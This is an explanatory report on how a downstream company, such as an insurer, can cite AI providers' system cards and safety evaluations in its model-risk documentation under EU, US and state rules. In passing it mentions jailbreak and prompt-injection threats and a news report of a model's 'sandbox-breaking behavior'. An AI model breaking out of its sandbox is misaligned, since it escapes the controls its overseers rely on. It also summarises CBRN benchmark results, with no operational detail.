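# Using AI providers' system cards and safety evaluations as evidence in a downstream company's model-risk documentation

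## What system cards are and why downstream companies cite them

A system card is a public report in which the developer of an AI model describes what the model can do, how the developer tested it for safety, and which safeguards surround it. Companies that build products on another firm's model cite these reports in their own risk records, especially for dangers they cannot test themselves. Suppose a bank wants to buy an insurer's claims assistant, which runs on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. The bank sends the insurer a questionnaire asking about cyberattacks and the model's CBRN risk, the risk that it helps someone make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The insurer's board or regulator could ask the same questions. The insurer employs actuaries, lawyers and software engineers, but none of them can judge whether a model's advice on growing a pathogen would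 work, so the insurer cites the system card's pages on weapons and hacking.

The provider is the company that develops a general-purpose model and offers it to others, either over an API (an interface that lets other software send requests to the model) or as downloadable weights (the model's numerical parameters). The insurer is a downstream company. Its model-risk file is its own record of the model's risks, the evidence, and the controls it applies. Inherited assurance is any confidence it draws from tests that someone else ran on a component.

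### From model card to system card

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in a 2019 paper as a one- or two-page description of a trained model's intended uses and how well it performs for different groups of people. In *Blueprints of Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) credit Meta with the next step, a proposal for "System-Level Transparency" based on the view that risk arises from the interaction of data, model and product, so describing the model alone is not enough. Meta's system cards explain to ordinary users how Facebook and Instagram rank the content they see.

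OpenAI used the name differently. It published a system card for its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022 and another for GPT-4 in March 2023. Both were mainly about risks, including how people might misuse the model, what outside experts found when they probed it, and what OpenAI had done in response. The insurer is looking for this kind of document. Providers still use different names, though. Google publishes "model cards" and Microsoft publishes "Transparency Notes". Sidhpurwala and colleagues expect the lack of a common format to confuse companies that want to compare products.

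System cards have also grown longer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, dated June 9, runs to 319 pages. The page count comes from Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a page on a software product's documentation site that kept an archived copy of the card after a US export-control directive cut off access to both models. Few people read such a document through. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews each major card as it appears, writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), his review of OpenAI's newest card, that he skips material that has to be there in case something goes wrong but looks as expected. A compliance officer, by contrast, often has to cite those unremarkable passages in a file.

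Providers also revise system cards after publishing them. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3 and amended it on three later days that month. It corrected the scores on a health benchmark after finding a misconfigured test, rewrote part of the alignment discussion, and added appendices on two further models and a line of always-on agents. Anthropic logged the first corrections to its June card after two days. If a company's file cites "the system card" without a date, readers cannot tell which version its author relied on.

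### What a current card contains

Most of a system card covers topics other than weapons and hacking. OpenAI's Astra card has 70 pages on training data, refusals, health advice, factual errors, alignment and related matters before the "Preparedness" chapter, which assesses the most dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, puts this assessment much earlier, right after the description of how OpenAI uses the model internally. It also separates the evaluations that bear on a threshold decision from "additional informational assessments", which helps anyone deciding what to quote.

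The first thing to pick out for a risk file is the capability finding, a claim about what the model can do when its safeguards are off or do not interfere. Its reliability depends on elicitation (the prompts, tools, computing budget and training that testers used to bring out the model's full ability) and on the harness (the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions). Weak elicitation or a weak harness can make a capable model look harmless, which is one reason providers test special versions of their models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reports testing skill at running covert influence campaigns on a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training.

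A safeguard finding is a claim about how well protections against misuse work. These protections include the model's own refusals, monitoring, access limits, and classifiers, which are separate automated filters that screen requests or answers and can block them. One example is Anthropic's statement that it found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past the refusals) of Opus 5.5.

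Capability findings and safeguard findings in the same system card can have opposite implications for risk. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports greater hacking ability than in any earlier model, but also greater resistance to jailbreaks than in its predecessor. A file that quoted only the jailbreak finding would be accurate but badly misleading. Safeguard findings also vary in how much of the protection they cover. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on Astra without the classifiers that protect the live service, and warns that the results measure only one layer of protection.

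The provider then weighs the evidence against its own thresholds. It may also report third-party evaluations, which are tests by a body other than the provider. Before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), Frontier Design and the research organisation METR tested the underlying model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). In a risk file, "independently tested" is nearly useless without a description of what was tested. For example, the METR work mentioned in the summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 concerned automated AI research, so it does not support a statement about biological weapons.

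### The threshold names

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, defined by the provider, that requires stronger safeguards. Each large provider sets its own thresholds and uses its own names for them.

OpenAI's are High and Critical, and they come from its Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI first published in December 2023. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm, as OpenAI put it in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Critical is the level above. For cyber, OpenAI gives two conditions, either of which is enough:

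- The model can find previously unknown flaws and build working exploits for them, at all levels of severity, in many well-defended critical systems and without human intervention.
- The model can devise and carry out new attack strategies from start to finish against well-defended targets when someone gives it only a broad goal.

Astra is the first model OpenAI has placed at Critical for cyber. At that level the framework requires safeguards even for use inside OpenAI.

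Anthropic uses the levels CB-1 and CB-2, where CB stands for chemical and biological. According to the model summaries on its Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026), a CB-1 model could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. This describes uplift, which is how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the other resources they have. CB-2 concerns novel weapons. Anthropic reasons that the scarcity of expert talent holds back their development, so it sets the threshold where a model could functionally replace that talent. In the Opus 5.5 summary, Anthropic also uses the older label "ASL-3" for the protections it applied to the model. In the summaries of the two September cards, it reports cyber results under a separate heading and states no comparable level for them.

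Google's Frontier Safety Framework defines Critical Capability Levels for each domain. A Critical Capability Level is the point at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm.

No conversion table exists between these schemes. High in biology and CB-1 are similar, but "novice" and "someone with a basic technical background" may not describe the same person. Both providers' named thresholds cover only two of the four kinds of weapon in the bank's questionnaire. OpenAI's tracked categories in the November card are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and Anthropic's CB levels cover only chemical and biological weapons.

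The label also doesn't show how sure the provider was. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, but said it had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition. In August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and by the September card it had concluded that the model met the threshold. Anthropic writes that it "treats" Claude Sonnet 5.5 as able to give CB-1 help. An entry that reads "the provider found the model to be High" may overstate the provider's conclusion.

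### Two meanings of "model risk"

The bank that sent the questionnaire probably already has a model risk department, which uses the term "model risk" in a different sense. In 2011 guidance, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, defined model risk as the potential for adverse consequences from decisions based on incorrect or misused model outputs. The harm typically falls on the bank itself, which misprices a loan or loses money or reputation. For the insurer, the equivalent is an assistant that misreads a policy and underpays a few hundred claims.

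AI providers mostly write about serious harm to other people, caused by someone misusing the model or by the model taking actions nobody authorised. These harms are far larger than a mispriced loan. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines harm as "severe" when it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI adds that its safeguards also address many lesser harms, but the thresholds are meant for severe ones.

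A system card is mostly about this second sense, while a model-risk file is often built for the first, so their overlap is modest. Cards contain general tests of factual accuracy, but an error rate on general questions is a poor guide to errors on motor claims. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, argue that downstream systems need evaluations specific to their context, and that the base model's developers often lack the necessary knowledge of that context.

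A system card's rating can change meaning when someone copies it into another company's risk file. Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Opus 5.5 (roughly, from the model acting in ways Anthropic did not intend) as "low". In the insurer's file, "low" may be a grade for expected financial loss, which is not what Anthropic rated. It seems better for the insurer to record misuse and unauthorised action in a separate entry, and to assess accuracy and fitness for purpose with tests on its own data.

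### Three kinds of downstream company

What a company can take from a card also depends on how it uses the model. The insurer described so far calls an unmodified model over an API. It writes instructions, connects its claims database and perhaps some tools, and sends requests to a model that the provider still hosts. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) says that such a company submits inputs and receives outputs without necessarily having any insight into what happens in between. It adds that each party in the chain generally sees and controls only the components it manages.

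Other companies fine-tune the model, meaning they train it further on their own examples, such as ten thousand settled claims. This changes the model, but the provider tested the original.

A company may instead download a model's weights and run them on its own or rented servers. It can then inspect the model's internals, which an API customer cannot do. But the weights don't include the classifiers and monitoring that the provider runs on its own service, so the company has to supply its own or do without. Some companies also fine-tune the weights they download, so they have the problems of fine-tuning as well.

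Even for an unmodified model, it matters whether a company uses the provider's own app, its API, a cloud reseller, a vetted-user programme or downloaded weights. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are one underlying model with two sets of safeguards, and a single card covers both. Anybody can use Fable, but organisations that want Mythos for security or biomedical work apply through verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). If a company's file names the card but not the configuration, a reader can't tell which safeguards apply.

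### Why they cite instead of testing

The most obvious reason to cite a provider's results is that it takes less work than repeating the tests. Reuel and colleagues describe relying on reported results as common practice when deciding whether to adopt a model, partly because it takes no computation. Their study covers social impacts such as bias and privacy, where a test may need little more than a dataset and some computing time. Testing for biological uplift can require specialists and human participants, and even providers limit how much of it they do. Anthropic ran only automated tests in this area for Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, reasoning that it is not at the frontier. Providers also apply results from one model to another. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 5.5 falls short of its higher thresholds largely because the more capable Opus 5.5 also does. The insurer is doing something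 similar, but it applies the result to a product the provider has not examined.

A second obstacle is that the tests involve hazardous information. To grade an answer about making a nerve agent, somebody has to know the right answer, and the company would then hold the questions and any correct answers the model gave. An insurer has no good reason to keep such material and no facilities to store it safely.

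Even a company with money and specialists would lack the access it needs to measure a model's capabilities. That requires a model with its safeguards off or out of the way, which ordinary customers don't get. Vetted users of Mythos get more permissive safeguards, but some remain. Over the API, the insurer can test only the model and its safeguards together, so a refusal doesn't show what the model could have done without them. Testing might also distort the results, because OpenAI trained Astra so that it can refuse more broadly for users flagged as potentially high-risk. If a company spent a week asking for working exploits and OpenAI flagged it, the company could see more cautious behavior than an ordinary user would.

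## What the rules require a downstream company to document

The EU's AI Act and US bank guidance set general duties. The AI Act requires the provider to hand over certain information about the model, and US bank regulators expect a bank to understand and check the products it buys. Neither tells a company like the insurer to test a model for weapons or hacking ability, or names CBRN risk as something to document about a model it buys. California and New York have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to publish safety documents, which other companies can cite.

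So the bank's question about CBRN risk probably comes from its own policy rather than from a statute. The insurer may still have to answer, since a contract can require it even if no law does. But the insurer's file should give the real reason for the entry, because a claim that "regulation requires" it is easy to check and often wrong.

### What the AI Act makes the provider hand over

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from the products that companies build on them. The main duty towards downstream companies is in paragraph 1(b) of the European Commission's *Article 53* (online edition, text as of July 27, 2026). The provider of a general-purpose model must draw up documentation, keep it up to date and make it available to companies that intend to integrate the model into their own AI systems.

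The insurer qualifies if it offers its claims assistant in the EU, because it builds the assistant. The bank only uses the finished product, which makes it a "deployer" under the Act. It can't demand the model's documentation from OpenAI or Anthropic under this paragraph, so it has to ask the insurer.

The documentation must give the insurer "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, enable it to meet its own duties under the Act, and contain at least the items in the European Commission's *Annex XII*. The table shows how each item applies to a CBRN or cyber entry.

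| Annex XII item | What it offers a CBRN or cyber entry |
|---|---|
| 1(a) Intended tasks, and the kinds of AI system the model can go into | Whether claims handling is a use the provider foresaw |
| 1(b) Acceptable use policies | Whether the provider forbids weapons work and hacking, but no evidence that the ban works |
| 1(c) Release date and methods of distribution | Which model this is and how customers can reach it |
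| 1(d) How the model interacts with outside hardware or software | Relevant to cyber risk if the model can operate tools |
| 1(e) Versions of relevant software | Helps to match the file to the product |
| 1(f) Architecture and number of parameters | Very little |
| 1(g) and 2(b) Type, format and maximum size of inputs and outputs | Very little |
| 1(h) Licence | Whether the company may modify the model |
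| 2(a) Technical means of integration, such as instructions for use and tools | The setup the provider expects |
| 2(c) Data used for training, testing and validation, including its type, origin and curation | Possibly, whether the provider filtered hazardous material out of the training data |

The list does not include evaluation results for CBRN, cyber or any other area. Item 2(c) mentions testing, but it covers the data used in the tests, so a provider could satisfy it without disclosing any scores.

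A company could argue that the provider owes it more than this. Annex XII is a minimum, and a company can hardly claim a good understanding of a model's capabilities without knowing, for instance, that it can write working exploits. The argument seems stronger for cyber capabilities than for CBRN. An insurer that connects a model to its internal systems needs to know what the model could do there, but none of the insurer's duties under the Act obviously depends on what the model knows about pathogens. Paragraph 1(b) also protects the provider's trade secrets and confidential business information, and a provider would surely invoke that protection to withhold detailed weapons results.

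### Where the test results go

The provider has to record its evaluation results for regulators rather than for downstream companies. Article 53(1)(a) requires technical documentation that covers the testing process and results, which the provider must give on request to national authorities and to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. For models "with systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable ones, Section 2 of Annex XI also requires the provider to describe its evaluation strategies and results and, where applicable, its adversarial testing. The authorities have to treat what they receive as confidential.

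Much of the detail on weapons and hacking reaches the AI Office through the Code of Practice, which was published in 2025 and is voluntary. Providers can use it to show compliance until a European standard exists. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta declined. A provider that signed the safety chapter sends the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before it releases a model with systemic risk. Under that chapter, the provider must always assess certain risks, including CBRN and cyber offence. The insurer has no right to see this report. The provider publishes a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and can leave out sensitive material.

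As a result, a public system card can contain far more information about weapons and hacking than the documents the Act entitles the insurer to receive. The Annex XII documentation is still worth keeping on file, mostly because it identifies the model and the conditions of use.

The Code's transparency chapter contains a Model Documentation Form, which marks each item as meant for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream companies. Signatories agree to give downstream companies the items marked for them. They also agree to answer requests for further information that a company needs to understand and integrate the model, normally within 14 days. The insurer could also ask in writing, for example, whether the safeguards in the system card apply to its access route, and file the answer. If the provider refuses, the refusal belongs in the file too.

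A company that downloads a smaller open model's weights may have nothing to cite beyond what the developer chose to publish. The European Commission's text exempts a provider from both documentation duties if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, architecture and usage information. The licence must allow people to access, use, modify and distribute the model, so a downloadable model with a restrictive licence doesn't automatically qualify. Models with systemic risk don't get the exemption.

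Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties of general-purpose model providers and fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A downstream company whose provider sends little or no documentation can file a complaint with the AI Office under Article 89. The Commission can also amend Annexes XI and XII as the technology develops, so it could add evaluation results to the list of required documentation without a new act of Parliament and the Council.

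### When the company has to write its own file in the EU

The Act requires extensive documentation from the insurer only if its product is "high-risk". This category includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set prices for life and health insurance. The company behind such a system must run a risk management process, test the system and keep its own technical documentation. A motor-claims assistant doesn't obviously fall into this category, but the insurer would be wise to record why it thinks the assistant isn't high-risk.

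The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act that took effect in July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. They now apply from December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as toys.

Article 25 determines who in the supply chain has these duties. A company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or adapts a general-purpose system for a high-risk use. (A separate test, based on computing power, determines when changing a model makes a company the provider of a new general-purpose model.) Article 25(4) requires the high-risk system's provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply.

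Article 25(4) gives a stronger right to information than Annex XII, and a lender that builds a credit-scoring tool on an API model could use it to ask for actual test results. But the lender is entitled only to what it needs for its own compliance, and the Act's risk management duty concerns the system's intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. The lender might therefore be entitled to results on cyberattacks if the tool can run code, but probably not to results on nerve agents.

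### US banks after April 2026

On April 17, 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 US guidance on model risk (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026). Bankers call the old guidance SR 11-7 and the new guidance SR 26-2, after the Federal Reserve's numbering. A vendor questionnaire that still mentions "SR 11-7 compliance" refers to a withdrawn document.

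The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* ends with a section on vendor products. The regulators concede that parts of such a product may be proprietary, so a bank may not get the code, data or methodology that it would have for a model of its own. They apply the same principles anyway. They call validation of vendor products important, "either by internal or outside parties", and describe sound practice as follows:

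- The bank develops an understanding of the vendor's model, including its conceptual soundness, its design, the data behind it and its performance.
- It keeps monitoring the model and analysing outcomes, to see whether the model is still accurate, reliable and fit for purpose.
- If it has the model customised, it documents, justifies and evaluates the adjustments.

The guidance gives a bank little support for treating a system card as validation by an outside party. It calls for critical review by people with enough expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to bring about changes. A provider's safety team has the expertise but isn't independent of the provider. A government institute that tested the model is more independent, but it didn't examine how the bank uses it.

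The methods don't carry over well either. Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what later happened. A bank can check a credit model by waiting to see which borrowers default, but it has no record of outcomes to check whether a model would help someone build a weapon. A system card therefore fits best in the part of the documentation about understanding the vendor's model. It can inform validation, but somebody else still has to do the validation.

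All of this applies to the insurer's assistant only by analogy. In a footnote, the regulators exclude generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), which they call "novel and rapidly evolving". Many chat assistants would fall outside the guidance even without the footnote, because it defines a model as a method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. The regulators say a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide the controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that this leaves bankers to sort out agentic AI for themselves.

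Even where the guidance applies, regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes the new text as more flexible than the old, with "streamlined" expectations for validating vendor models. The definition of model risk now refers to adverse *financial* consequences, which takes it even further from the mass-casualty harms that a system card's thresholds describe.

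In Canada, by contrast, the federal financial regulator's revised guideline expressly includes AI and machine learning and applies equally to models that an institution builds and models that it buys, according to Torys' *OSFI Updates And Expands Scope Of Guideline E-23 For AI Governance* (2025). The guideline takes effect on May 1, 2027, and also covers property and casualty insurers. A federally regulated Canadian motor insurer would therefore have to apply the guideline to its claims assistant, regardless of what its bank customers asked for.

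In April the US regulators said they planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management, particularly banks' use of generative and agentic AI. The OCC has since issued its own document.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

On November 4, 2026, the OCC published Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence*, with a framework for examiners who review banks' use of AI. "Super Intelligence" is the federal government's new term for artificial intelligence, and it includes ordinary chat assistants. The framework has sixteen components, and the OCC describes it as more applicable to generative and agentic systems, which the April guidance leaves out.

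The OCC's supervisory framework for AI creates no new duties. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) points out that banks don't have to assess themselves against it. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) notes that most of the wording is permissive, about what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. But examiners will have the framework's considerations at hand when they visit, and Steptoe advises banks to be ready to show how they approve, test, monitor and control their more consequential AI systems. Steptoe's suggested records include risk assessments, limits on what a system may do unaided, test results, override procedures and reports of past incidents.

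Component 2.5 deals with model risk. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC regards some of the usual principles as instructive for these systems. It also says a bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its checks to several factors, including reliance on third-party or continuously updated models. Taken alone, this could lead a bank to check a bought-in model more because it knows less about it, or less because it can't look inside.

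Other summaries suggest that the OCC is concerned about too little validation. The National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* reports that conventional validation may be insufficient for systems that rely on third-party foundation models, change frequently or give different answers to the same question. Steptoe describes the same concern about validation at a single point in time, since updates, new prompts or third-party changes can alter how a system behaves. A system card is also evidence from a single point in time. If the provider replaces the model behind the API in March, a card from the previous September no longer describes the model the company is using.

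Component 2.9 covers vendors. The OCC doubts that ordinary service agreements and security reviews deal adequately with AI, and the National Law Review lists what it encourages banks to consider:

- how far the provider's AI agents can reach into the bank's systems and data, and whether the bank can see what they do
- whether the contract settles who is responsible for model errors and for harm to customers
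- whether the vendor must give advance notice of material changes to the model
- whether the bank has the right to monitor, test, restrict or stop using the system

Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026) reports the OCC's view that outsourcing a system's development or hosting doesn't generally shift the bank's accountability for managing the risks of its use. The firm goes further in its own commentary and calls the bank "fully accountable" even for AI inside a vendor's product. The word "generally" allows for exceptions, but a bank would be unwise to depend on one.

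Greenberg Traurig also draws attention to "fourth parties", companies that supply the AI in a vendor's product but have no contract with the bank. In the running example, the insurer is the bank's vendor, and OpenAI or Anthropic is the fourth party. The bank can't negotiate notice of model changes with the fourth party, so it asks the insurer, which can only pass on what its own contract provides. The insurer should check that its provider has promised it at least 30 days' warning of a new model before promising the bank the same.

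The framework contains much less about the dangers covered in a system card's preparedness chapter. Examiners may classify a use by its potential consequences, the system's autonomy and the degree of human oversight, rather than by the sophistication of the technology. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. Under this approach, a provider's High rating for biology wouldn't by itself move the claims assistant into a higher tier. Mayer Brown infers that the harms to weigh are those to customers, counterparties, markets, critical operations and the bank itself. Misuse of a model to make weapons doesn't fit easily into any of these categories.

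The framework does cover cyber risk, but mostly as attacks on the bank's AI system. Another National Law Review article lists the threats that the OCC identifies, including prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that the system reads), poisoned data or models, theft of the model and leaks of sensitive information. The cyber thresholds in a system card measure whether the model could carry out attacks itself. An entry headed "cyber risk" needs to cover both, and a provider's capability finding is weak evidence of how well the claims assistant resists prompt injection.

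### State examiners and New York's cyber rule

State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). Their umbrella organisation, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), released an AI guide for examiners on September 16, 2026. The National Law Review's *CSBS Releases Artificial Intelligence Supervisory Framework for State Examiners* describes a core guide with opening questions and a list of documents to request; a more detailed work programme; and an optional worksheet for sorting AI uses by risk. Supplements for companies other than banks cover vendors, model risk and consumer protection. The guide imposes no new legal requirements, and each state decides how much of it to use.

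The guide is likely to lead to more requests for inventories. PYMNTS's *Exam Prep* explains that an institution that claims to use no AI could still have to produce its vendor list and records of recent platform changes, because a vendor may have added AI in a routine update. Legal 500's *CSBS Releases AI Supervisory Framework For Regulated Financial Institutions* (2026) reports that the guide also singles out agentic and third-party AI for closer scrutiny. The same article describes a bulletin in which Michigan's Department of Insurance and Financial Services says it expects the companies it regulates to maintain a written programme for developing and using AI systems. A bulletin like this may matter more to the insurer than the bank examiners' guide, because insurers answer to insurance regulators.

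New York comes closest to giving a company a regulatory reason to read the cyber chapter of a system card. Its Department of Financial Services requires companies under its Cybersecurity Regulation, including insurers it licenses, to carry out risk assessments and keep them current. On September 10, 2026, the department published guidance on how to do so. The guidance creates no new obligations but names frontier AI models as a technology that may materially change a company's cyber risk, according to the National Law Review's *State Regulators Sharpen Focus on AI Risk Management and Supervision*.

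This applies whether or not the company uses such a model, because attackers might use one. An insurer whose assistant runs on a small, weak model could cite the finding that GPT-6 Astra reached OpenAI's Critical level for cyber as evidence about the attacks it may face. The insurer doesn't need to make an argument about its own product to cite this finding, but it does need to note who can use the model's full abilities, since OpenAI restricts access to them.

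### Frontier laws as a source of documents

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. It doesn't cover companies that only use a model through an API, such as the insurer.

The law matters to downstream companies because of what large developers must now publish: a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk and, when they release a new frontier model, summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They can publish the summaries in a system card, so the law now requires some of what these developers used to include voluntarily.

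SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. One route it covers is expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. OpenAI's and Anthropic's named thresholds cover only the first two, so an insurer that has to answer for all four has a reason to look for radiological and nuclear risks in the provider's SB 53 material. The law's cyber route covers only attacks that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, which leaves out much of the help it might give a human hacker.

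Developers can redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. This gives the insurer some reason to trust that the provider reports its results honestly. It doesn't guarantee that the tests were good, and the law doesn't require the developer to commission an outside audit.

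New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, closely follows the Californian text. It also targets large developers, and its main effect on a downstream company will be to give those developers another reason to publish.

### How far each regime lets a company rely on the provider

Under all of these regimes, a company may cite a system card, but the card is not sufficient on its own. The company also remains responsible for its own use of a model. The EU places that responsibility on whoever puts the system on the market under its own name, and US bank regulators hold the bank responsible even when a vendor hosts everything.

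The rules differ most on where the information should come from. The AI Act is based on the assumption that a downstream company will rely on its provider, and it gives the company a legal right to a fixed set of documents, which omit the test results. US bank regulators expect a bank to check what it buys but give it no right to anything from a model provider. The bank has to get the necessary access by contract, which is a lot to ask when it is two steps away from the model. California's rules make some of the test results public but put no duty on anyone who reads them.

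The best evidence on CBRN and cyber risk therefore tends to come from public assessments of catastrophic risk, which are written for a general audience and without knowledge of the insurer's claims assistant. If the insurer cites one, it has to explain how the findings relate to that product. The Annex XII papers are addressed to companies like the insurer, which can reasonably take the licence and the methods of distribution from them without further checking.

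## What a system card establishes about CBRN risk

The part of a system card on chemical and biological weapons ends with a judgement about a threshold, such as "CB-1 but not CB-2". The insurer may want to copy this judgement into its file because it is short and seems to answer the bank's question. Providers base it on test scores, comparisons with human experts, sessions in which specialists plan an attack with the model's help, and sometimes trials that compare people who have the model with people who don't. None of this evidence measures how likely an attack is. In the cards from the second half of 2026, the evidence is fairly detailed for biology, thin for chemistry, and hard to find for radiological and nuclear weapons.

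### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, so a provider can run it on every new model and compare the results. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran three on known biological weapons:

- Two long virology tasks test whether the model can plan how to acquire a pathogen from start to finish. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable.
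- The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) contains questions, some with images, about problems in laboratory work. The model scored 0.58.
- A DNA design test checks whether the model can get around the screening that DNA suppliers apply to orders. The model met all the criteria for one pathogen out of ten.

A benchmark can measure the wrong thing. Anthropic plans to drop the DNA test because it doubts that the scores show whether the designs would work. The automatic grading may reject valid approaches and pass some that would fail in a laboratory. Small differences between models don't mean much either. When Anthropic updated its VCT software, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, reversing their order. A gap of three or four points is too small to justify calling one model safer than another in a risk file.

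The format of the questions can also hide a real difference between models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a case from OpenAI's card for o3, a model released in April 2025. OpenAI reported that o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). It had used an easier version of the test, in which the model picks one correct answer from a list. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind the test, recommends a version in which the model has to identify every correct answer. When SecureBio tested both models that way, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. A company that relied on the card would have recorded no improvement from o1 to o3. OpenAI couldn't have followed SecureBio's recommendation, because it was published after the card came out.

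A reader could make the same mistake with a 2026 card by comparing Mythos 5.1's 58% with o3's 59% from 17 months earlier and concluding that models had not improved at virology. The better comparison is probably o3's 44%, because Anthropic compares its score with an expert average of 22.1%, and Reed and colleagues note that the expert scores come from the harder version.

Refusals can also make a test understate a model's capability, because a refused question earns no credit even if the model could have answered it. OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model for approved organisations, shows how large the effect can be. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that it has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra and no extra training, and differs only in the limits on its answers and the list of permitted users. On a test of knowledge relevant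 to biological risk, Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and scored 63.3%, while Rosalind refused 9.4% and scored 78.3%.

OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, to estimate how much ability refusals might hide. By this measure Rosalind scored 85.0%, above the 80% that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability, and it passed the High mark on three of four evaluations. OpenAI kept the model at High for biology and chemistry. Because Rosalind and Astra have the same weights, a company that uses Astra should cite these results as evidence of what Astra can do. The 63.3% partly reflects Astra's refusals, which can change after release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of harmless biology prompts to 57% in early November.

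Scores also depend on the test setup, including the tools a model can use. Infobae reports that OpenAI lowered Astra's score on a test called World Class Bio from 61.6% to 59.2% on October 30. Astra had web search in the original run, but the models it was compared with did not.

### Comparison with human experts

A score is hard to interpret without knowing how well people do on the same test. Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved but not whether it was good. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The VCT comparison was uneven because the experts had taken the harder version of that test.

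A low score relative to experts is useful evidence that a model lacks an ability, provided the testers elicited the model's best performance. A high score is harder to interpret, because someone who can answer questions about a failed experiment may still be unable to carry out the experiment successfully, whether they know the answers themselves or get them from a model.

The comparison also depends on how much time and computing each side gets. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used a task from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics in which the model studies measurements of RNA sequences, predicts the scores of other sequences and designs new ones. Dyno had given the task to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. They had two to three hours, and the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens (units of text). The model beat at least three quarters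 of the participants on design and 90% on prediction. Anthropic considers this an early, "necessary but insufficient" indicator of the ability to design new sequences.

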